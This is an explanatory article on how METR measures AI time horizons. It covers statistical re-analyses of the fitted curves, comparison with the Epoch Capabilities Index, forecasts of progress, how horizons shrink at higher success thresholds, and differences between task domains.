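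People and AI can also be given equal amounts of money instead of equal hours. Kwa and colleagues priced an expert's time at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost for the same task. At that rate, eight hours of human work cost about $1,150, enough for at least ten AI runs of an eight-hour task if each costs a tenth as much or less. If a reliable check can pick out the best of ten attempts, equal money favours AI much more than equal time does. Without such a check, someone has to read all ten, and the budget should include the cost of their time.

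### What "a longer horizon than a human" could mean

The claim that an AI system has a longer horizon than a human may only mean that its 50% horizon exceeds the baseliners' 98 minutes. That has been true since April 2025 by METR's original estimate for o3, but the human figure reflects pay and persistence as well as skill. The claim could also mean that the system is more reliable than people at every task length up to some limit. For Opus 4.5, that limit ranges from half an hour to hundreds of thousands of years. Or it could mean that the system can carry out a project that would take a person years, which no timed human attempt comes close to testing.

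Experiments can settle a comparison between an AI system and people if it specifies the people, the tasks, the hours and the help allowed. For example, METR could check within weeks whether "given eight hours and no assistance, this system completes more of these 50 tasks than these engineers do." The check requires a success rate for each side but no human time horizon, and its result holds only for a budget of eight hours.

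## Statistical re-analyses: does human time predict what AI finds hard

METR and several outside statisticians have analysed the same runs using other formulas, partly to test METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The assumption roughly holds across the full range of task lengths but fails within part of it, which affects what a doubling of the horizon means.

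### METR's checks on its own formula

The horizon of the best model depends noticeably on how METR fits the curve. Correcting a mistake that METR explains in its March note lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12. The fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made the curves shallower than the runs supported. For a model that passes most of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is overestimated. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

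METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better, which means that mistakes on easy tasks had raised the original estimate. Under the formula, a strong model should pass nearly all very short tasks, so a few failures there force a shallow curve. That curve then crosses 50% among the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain it.

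METR compared its formula with eleven alternatives, and for Opus 4.6 the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. To see which formula predicts best, METR hid all of a model's runs on one family of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results, then repeated this for every family. The formula that predicted best gives all AI systems the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

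If all systems have the same slope, their curves never cross, and they rank in the same order at every success rate and task length. If slopes differ, the order can change. Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.4, while system B has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.8. A leads at 50%, but B leads at 80%, with a horizon of 54 minutes to A's 22. METR's result suggests that the suite has too few tasks to measure differences in slope usefully, though it doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. A claim that one model is better at 50% and another at 80% therefore needs more evidence than two fitted curves.

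The shared slope also makes the result less sensitive to errors in task length. When length estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for such errors lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% when the model had its own slope and by 6% with the shared slope. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that none was needed.

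Changing the tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as changing the formula. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on the public RE-Bench research problems. It succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

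### Letting difficulty bend

Nguyen and Fithian start from the shared-slope formula and drop its remaining assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

logit p(t) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability, β is the slope that all systems share, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve may be steep in some places and flat in others, but it may never fall. If f is a straight line, the formula is the shared-slope version again.

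Their fuller model uses item response theory and gives each task its own AI difficulty, θ:

logit p = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + an adjustment for the task's family + an adjustment for the task itself

This model allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in how hard they are for AI, whereas METR's formula treats them as equally hard. If systems that pass most two-hour tasks keep failing a particular one, the estimate of its difficulty, θ, rises. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result. A computer estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the curve together, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

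A flexible curve will always fit the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line, so the models need to be compared on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions in several ways, including the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the system passes and 0.64 if it fails. Both models did better than the shared-slope formula on all twelve combinations of score and weighting.

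The improvement came largely from six systems of GPT-4's generation, with published horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three formulas give nearly the same curves for the strongest systems, so these results barely change the top of METR's chart. METR had tried flexible curves without success. Nguyen and Fithian say this was probably because it fitted a separate curve to each system. A single system's results contain too little information to determine the curve's shape.

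### The flat stretch

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was on average barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

Two analyses from February 2026 found a roughly straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI results alone, then compared it with human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss also found little overall curvature, but tasks of equal length varied widely in difficulty. A sizeable share were as hard for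 AI as typical tasks 22 times as long.

Neither result rules out the flat stretch. The suite's tasks take humans from about one second to 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only four of them, so a straight line can fit well over the whole range and still be wrong in the middle.

Liu and colleagues also tested the link outside METR's suite. They used only AI results to predict how long people would need for the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first human solvers' times. However, they had to leave out every challenge that no model had solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty. This excluded any challenges that people solve quickly but AI never solves, which would be the clearest counterexamples.

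Nobody has established why the curve flattens. One possible cause is that people spent much of their time in 5-to-15-minute tasks on instructions and submitting answers, so a task recorded as 10 minutes might contain anything from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. Ordinary timing errors are a less likely cause. They would weaken the link between time and difficulty, but METR saw no clear sign that they were worse at some task lengths than at others, so they should flatten the whole curve, not just one part of it. The flat stretch could also come from the particular tasks METR included, in which case a new suite would have flat stretches at other task lengths.

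The straight part of the curve also has a weakness at the long end. In the discussion under Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. If researchers estimated the length of the others partly from how difficult they looked, length and difficulty would appear more closely linked than they are.

### What a doubling is worth

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In their fit, systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar success rates at every task length, whereas equally large steps elsewhere on the scale correspond to clearly different success rates.

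Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 0.4 log-odds between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks and by 2.4 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. A system with a 3-minute horizon would already pass 40% of 30-minute tasks, but a system with a 30-minute horizon would pass only 8% of 5-hour tasks. If ability rose by 0.2 log-odds a month, the horizon would take two months to grow from 3 to 30 minutes and a year to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Its doubling time would lengthen from about 18 days to 3.6 months even though AI was improving at a constant rate.

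So if the fitted curve is right, the claim that every doubling of the horizon is an equal gain doesn't hold even within METR's software tasks. It would also fail for much longer tasks if, as Cotra suggests, very long projects can be split into shorter ones.

The flat stretch may also help explain why METR's chart did not clearly separate some models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, complains that the published intervals cannot distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released 15 months later and, in the post's view, obviously more capable. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the 50% point by many minutes. The two models may therefore have clearly different overall success rates and still have overlapping intervals for their horizons.

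### Ability without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also gives each system an ability score, α, which can be plotted without converting it into minutes. To compare these scores with METR's chart, they drew them as

2^(u + vα) minutes

and picked the constants u and v that brought them closest to the published horizons. The two constants only set the zero point and the unit. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, meaning that they accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. They matched better than the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their own improved curve.

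This is because METR's formula uses a system's results over the whole suite. The flat stretch affects only part of the suite, and the straight line passes through the middle. A published horizon of 8 minutes therefore summarizes the system's overall results well, but is a poor estimate of the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be measuring ability, although it is intended to measure a time horizon. They add that the coincidence would have disappeared if the curve had bent further from a straight line.

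The vertical axis of METR's chart can be read as showing either ability scores or the real length of tasks. If it shows ability scores, each doubling is an equal step in log-odds, though that equality depends on the choice of a logistic curve. If it shows the real length of tasks, the doublings are unequal and some of the plotted points are in the wrong place. The first reading is good enough for following the trend over several years, but a company that wants to know whether a model can handle its ten-minute jobs needs the second.

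The match of 0.996 is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because both sets of numbers come from the same runs. Any sensible summaries of those runs would probably agree closely, and *How to game the METR plot* had already found this for plain accuracy. Testing whether the ability extends beyond METR's tasks requires other benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores models without using human task-completion times. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores only models with at least four benchmark results. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

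The table lists Epoch AI's scores for seven models alongside their METR horizons. The second column includes 90% intervals.

| Model | Epoch index | 50% horizon | METR suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 5 min | first |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 59 min | first |
| o3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 1 h 32 min | first |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | 2 h 17 min | first |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 4 h 49 min | first |
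| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | about 5.9 h | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | about 12 h | 1.1 |

Over long periods the two measures agree well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the index rose by 23.8 points, which should mean 4.8 doublings of METR's horizon, and the horizon did double 4.8 times. The measures agree much less closely for models released within a few months of each other. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are level on the index, but Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 on the index, slightly above Opus 4.6, yet in March 2026 Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that chance could explain either mismatch.

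In both pairs, Anthropic's model does relatively better on METR's tasks. The choice of tasks may explain some of this. The index puts Opus 4.6 only 1.7 points above GPT-5.2, or about a third of a doubling, while METR's figures put it a full doubling ahead. METR's lead shrinks to about 0.3 doublings if its public tasks are left out, assuming GPT-5.2's horizon changes as little as most models' did. This match with the index could easily be a coincidence, since it is only one case, but it shows that a few research problems can account for the whole disagreement.

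Similar methods also rank models differently when they use different benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index ranks them the other way round. They attribute the difference to the mix of benchmarks, which is an example of the weighting problem from measurement theory.

The agreement across years is weaker evidence for a single scale than it looks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order. Benchmarks from different fields agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79), which supports a common factor. But Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, including those for METR's horizons. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at programming, mathematics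 and translation even if progress in each is unrelated to progress in the others.

The same caution applies to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch. It uses Anthropic's own version of the index to predict the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99. It forecasts horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The fit covers one company's successive models, which tend to improve at everything together. METR's longest task is 30 hours, so its suite could not test the Mythos Preview forecast.

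### Has progress sped up?

Both measures show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. On METR's second suite, horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier releases and checking how well each predicted the following six months. The index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score all showed acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times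 as fast. Acceleration in the logarithm of the horizon means that horizons grew faster than a single exponential.

A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate all emphasize programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and developers can train on them directly. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress in that kind of work, but little evidence about progress in other work.

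### Several futures fit the same past

Even on software, the data do not determine which curve progress is following. Moss fitted four growth curves for ability to the results from METR's second suite. The curves fit past results about equally well, but their average forecasts for the 50% horizon differ widely.

| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
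| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the linear shape or something slightly faster. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though all of them fitted poorly around a visible bend in 2024. The bend also reconciles his results with Epoch's rejection of a single straight line. Epoch's data include several releases from before the bend, whereas Moss's main analysis mostly covers the period after it, when a constant doubling time of about 4.3 months fits well. There is good evidence that growth changed pace in 2024, but very little about whether it has been speeding up or slowing down since.

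Later results can rule out particular curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and found that growth had been steepest in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR's best horizons were about an hour and a half in April 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes in August, which implies a ceiling of between 3 and 4.6 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

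Ge and colleagues meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve, and puts the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which gives no sign of a slowdown. But growth in such a model would slow gradually, and a few months of results on a new set of tasks are too little to rule the model out.

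## Repeated runs: how the horizon depends on the success rate demanded

Nearly all the horizons quoted so far are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that nobody checks. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but the calculations in METR's March note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, about a tenth as long.

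In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The published gap is wider for later models. In the table, the 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's GPT-5 report, as cited by tdo. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is calculated from its 50% horizon and its slope of 0.40.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
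| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | about 26 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 10 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. The two models' figures come from different task suites, and part of the gap comes from the way METR fits the curve, so it may not mean that reliability is falling behind. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 96 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five.

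Failures on easy tasks lengthened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon but shortened its 80% horizon. When METR counted the failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Errors in the human times also tend to make 80% horizons too short, perhaps by about 20%, though METR could not rule out anything from no effect to 50%. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best system of November 2026. If that is five to ten times the system's 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be between 2.7 and 5.4 hours.

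### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule in 2025 for how the horizon should shrink as the threshold rises. Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. An agent that gets through one hour of work with probability s then gets through two hours with probability s × s, because it has to survive both. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

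p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent that succeeds at a day's work 50% of the time would succeed at two days' work 25% of the time.

To find the horizon at another success rate q, set p(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon (a factor of 0.0145). Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At the 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by just under two years.

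The rule was fairly accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Ord examined. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For Opus 4.6, it predicts 10 minutes at 99% and 3.9 hours at 80%, but METR's fit gives 70 minutes at 80%. On a 70-minute task, the rule predicts that the model will fail about one time in fifteen, while METR's curve gives one in five. The mismatch is smaller with the shared-slope fit, where the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes and the fitted value is 96 minutes. Opus 4.6 fails short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from its performance on long ones.

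### Falling risk or mixed tasks

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his assumption that an agent's hazard rate is constant. This rate is the agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it has not failed so far. He concluded that it probably falls as the work proceeds, because Weibull fits to METR's runs gave every model a shape parameter below 1, which indicates a falling hazard rate. The values clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed as models improved, so progress had come from lowering the risk at every stage of a task by the same proportion.

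A system with a 12-hour horizon and a shape of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours, much closer to the measured figure than 3.9 hours. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. He had expected its hazard to fall faster than other models' hazards, as seems to happen with people, but its shape parameter was about the same as the other models'. He suspected that the mismatch between its two horizons was noise.

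However, mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten an AI system's curve, just as mixing strong and weak baseliners can flatten the human curve. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose also that its half-life is 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

| Human time of the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
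|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of three hours. With a single constant failure rate, it would complete 79% of one-hour tasks and 2% of 16-hour tasks, so the averages look just like those from a failure rate that falls as the agent works, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail during a task.

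Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved it in November 2026. If the 80% horizon on a METR curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mix of tasks can produce exactly that curve whether each task's hazard is constant, falling or rising. By METR's fits, GPT-5 and both Opus models are in this range. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same success rate at every task length.

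Repeated runs of the same task carry extra information. In the example, the agent completes 45% of four-hour tasks. If all four-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). With the mix of easy and hard tasks, both succeed 36% of the time, because a success shows that the task is probably easy.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. For most of the strongest models, the results suggested a rising hazard, but on the second suite that finding disappeared when only tasks with measured human times were included. The finding also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm.

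To test whether such an assumption can fail, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model showed a bigger drop at greater lengths.

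These were arithmetic exercises, so they don't show that the early parts of METR's long software tasks are harder too, but they do mean we may learn little from a failed four-hour task about what happens in its fourth hour. To find out, METR would have to record whether each run was still on track at fixed points, using tasks that begin alike but differ in length.

### Unreliable runs or unsuitable tasks

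The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as runs, and in METR's data the differences between tasks matter more than the differences between runs. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs by model and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the model and the length of the task.

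Some agreement would occur anyway, since a strong model passes almost all very short tasks and a weak one fails almost all long ones. The excess over 60% shows that tasks of equal length differ greatly in whether a particular model can do them. Temporary faults that affect several runs at once, such as a failing server, could in principle also raise agreement. Zhao compared runs made close together with runs made at different times and found no clear sign of this, though the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

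Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks that take people around two hours and never solved another third. If each run has an independent 50% chance on the remaining third, four runs give at least one success on 65% of the tasks, compared with 94% if every task had that chance. More retries can't raise the 65% above 67%.

The same pattern makes a model more dependable on tasks it has already done well. With these thirds, one success raises the chance that the next run of the same task will succeed from 50% to 83%. Four runs would all succeed on 35% of the tasks, compared with 6% if the runs were independent. A company with a recurring job can therefore learn more by trying the model on that job a few times than from the model's horizon, provided someone can tell whether the result is right.

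Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that measured this kind of consistency directly. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If success depended only on length and chance, each run would need an 84% success rate for all four to succeed half the time. This horizon would then equal the 84% horizon, which is shorter than the 80% horizon and so at least four times shorter than the 50% horizon for every model in the first table. For users who need consistent results on the same task, the usable task length therefore falls less than the 80% horizon implies, but this doesn't apply to users who hand over a new task each time.

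### When the threshold changes the order

Some models' fitted curves have different slopes and cross, so which model has the longer horizon can depend on the success rate demanded. At 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's. At 80%, the two were nearly equal, at 26 and 25 minutes. At 90%, the fitted curves give GPT-5 the longer horizon, about 10 minutes compared with 6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 also had a longer horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50%, but reportedly a shorter one at 80%.

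If those curves are right, the better model depends on how much a failure matters. For work that a program can check, such as making tests pass, Opus 4.5 would be better because it completes more of the long tasks. For short jobs that nobody reviews, GPT-5 would be slightly safer.

However, the reversal may come from the formula. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the other. In its January note, METR warns that doing better on the long tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon could therefore be lower partly because it did well on long tasks. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what he took to be Opus 4.5, up from 26 minutes on the first suite. That change is large enough to reverse a lead of a few minutes. Because of this, and because the shared-slope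 formula predicts better, the rankings at 80% and 90% are weak evidence that one model is more reliable than another.

A more direct test would compare the two models' raw success rates on tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, without fitting a curve. It would need many more tasks of that length than the suite has.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. His argument concerns the spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and that the other tasks of that length are either easier or harder by 2.2 log-odds. It then has a 99% chance on the easier tasks and a 50% chance on the harder ones, an average of about 74%. The hard tasks lower the average much more than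 the easy ones raise it, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

At 50% the two effects cancel, because the same spread gives success rates of 90% and 10%, which still average 50%. A 50% horizon is therefore the same for a task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical case, and a randomly chosen task, which he calls the marginal case. An 80% horizon differs between the two cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes in the typical case and 0.8 minutes in the marginal case, while METR had published 15 minutes. He considered the marginal figure the one that matters in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance how hard a task will be.

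METR's researchers agreed with Moss that the marginal figure is the one that matters, but disagreed that METR had reported the typical one. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss then conceded that METR's figure was not the typical one, but he did not accept that it was the marginal one either. For the model that the METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

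A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also averaged over the spread in difficulty. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. He guessed that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss had treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also averages over the spread, and for the strongest systems its curves are close to those of the shared-slope formula. The tenfold error therefore looks unlikely, but an error of a factor of two in either direction is quite possible.

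### Why 50%, and why not 99%

METR chose 50% mainly because it is the easiest threshold to estimate. Its January note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and a check on the main result. It worked well as a check, since Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. The 50% horizon also depends less on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternative curves lower it by up to 35% for recent models but raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

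At 99% the choice of curve determines almost everything. The table gives the horizons that four curves imply for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 12 h | 3.9 h | 10 min |
| Weibull with shape 0.6 | 12 h | 1.8 h | 37 seconds |
| METR's curve, model's own slope | 12 h | 70 min | about 20 seconds |
| METR's curve, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 2 min |

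The estimates at a 99% success rate differ by a factor of about 30. Ord also compared Weibull curves with METR's type of curve. The two types fit the measured results about equally well, but he reported a twentyfold difference between them at 99%. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

Measuring a 99% horizon instead of extrapolating it would take a far larger suite. METR estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tasks in a row, so it takes roughly 300 straight successes to rule out a higher failure rate. METR's second suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task more often would not make up for this, because repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result and provide little information about tasks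 outside the suite.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them, or about five in a suite of 228, were broken or unfairly scored, even a perfect model could not succeed on more than 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same five tasks would make little difference to a 50% horizon.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but both trends come from the same two-parameter curves, so their agreement is weak evidence about rare failures. People would have trouble with a 99% standard too. METR's own staff had a 95% success rate on the very short tasks, so they would have no 99% horizon.

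## Comparisons across software, reasoning and visual tasks

Changing the kind of task can shorten a recent model's horizon a hundredfold, compared with five- to tenfold for raising the success threshold from 50% to 80%. In July 2025 METR compared its software horizons with estimates for mathematics, science questions, video and computer use. The best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by screen and mouse. That is about one to two and a half minutes if the reference is the horizon of about 100 minutes on METR's own suite.

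### Where the human times came from

For this study, METR looked for existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new tests. It also included self-driving cars and robot arms, where measuring tasks by human time has its own problems.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first suite | software and research | timed professionals, some estimates |
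| SWE-bench Verified | bugs in open-source projects | annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | one author's usual times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| MATH | competition mathematics | one author timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | practice versions of a US mathematics contest | the three-hour exam, divided among its 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | average of two experts' times |
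| WebArena | errands on copies of websites | recorded human sessions |
| OSWorld | desktop jobs done by screen, mouse and keyboard | length of human demonstrations |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |

Most of these human completion times are much less reliable than those in METR's own suite. If they were all wrong by a factor of two, there would still clearly be a 40- to 100-fold gap, but the ranking of mathematics against software would not hold.

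That ranking also depends on how METR treated human failures. For OSWorld, MATH and the AIME, it divided the working time by the share of people who succeed, which gives the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until someone succeeded. For the AIME, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that a strong contestant solves the last question 10% of the time. The last question then takes about 24 minutes of work but counts as a four-hour task. METR did not make this adjustment for its own suite and warned that this may make software horizons look short by comparison.

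### How one score becomes a horizon

For some benchmarks METR had separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, and could fit both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. For others only an overall percentage was public, and one number can't determine two unknowns. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h that reproduces the score:

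score = average over all tasks of σ(0.6 × log₂(h/t))

Here t is each task's human time, and σ, as before, converts log-odds into a probability. For multiple-choice questions, METR added a correction for lucky guesses.

On OSWorld, for example, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best agent of spring 2025 scored 42.5% (Ho, 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*). Dividing 112 seconds by METR's more exact success rate of 72.4% gives 155 seconds. The agent's score is −0.30 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task time, its 50% horizon is half a doubling below the task time, or about 109 seconds if every task took 155 seconds.

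On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. The shortcut works worst when a score is close to 0% or 100%. For an agent that scores 95%, it gives a horizon of 30 times the typical task length if the slope is 0.6, and 900 times the typical task length if the slope is 0.3.

METR found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in software, mathematics and science, including about every three months on the AIME and every four on its own task suite. Horizons for computer use grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. This lag is consistent with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, since growing 40- to 100-fold takes 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. Self-driving improved much more slowly, but METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

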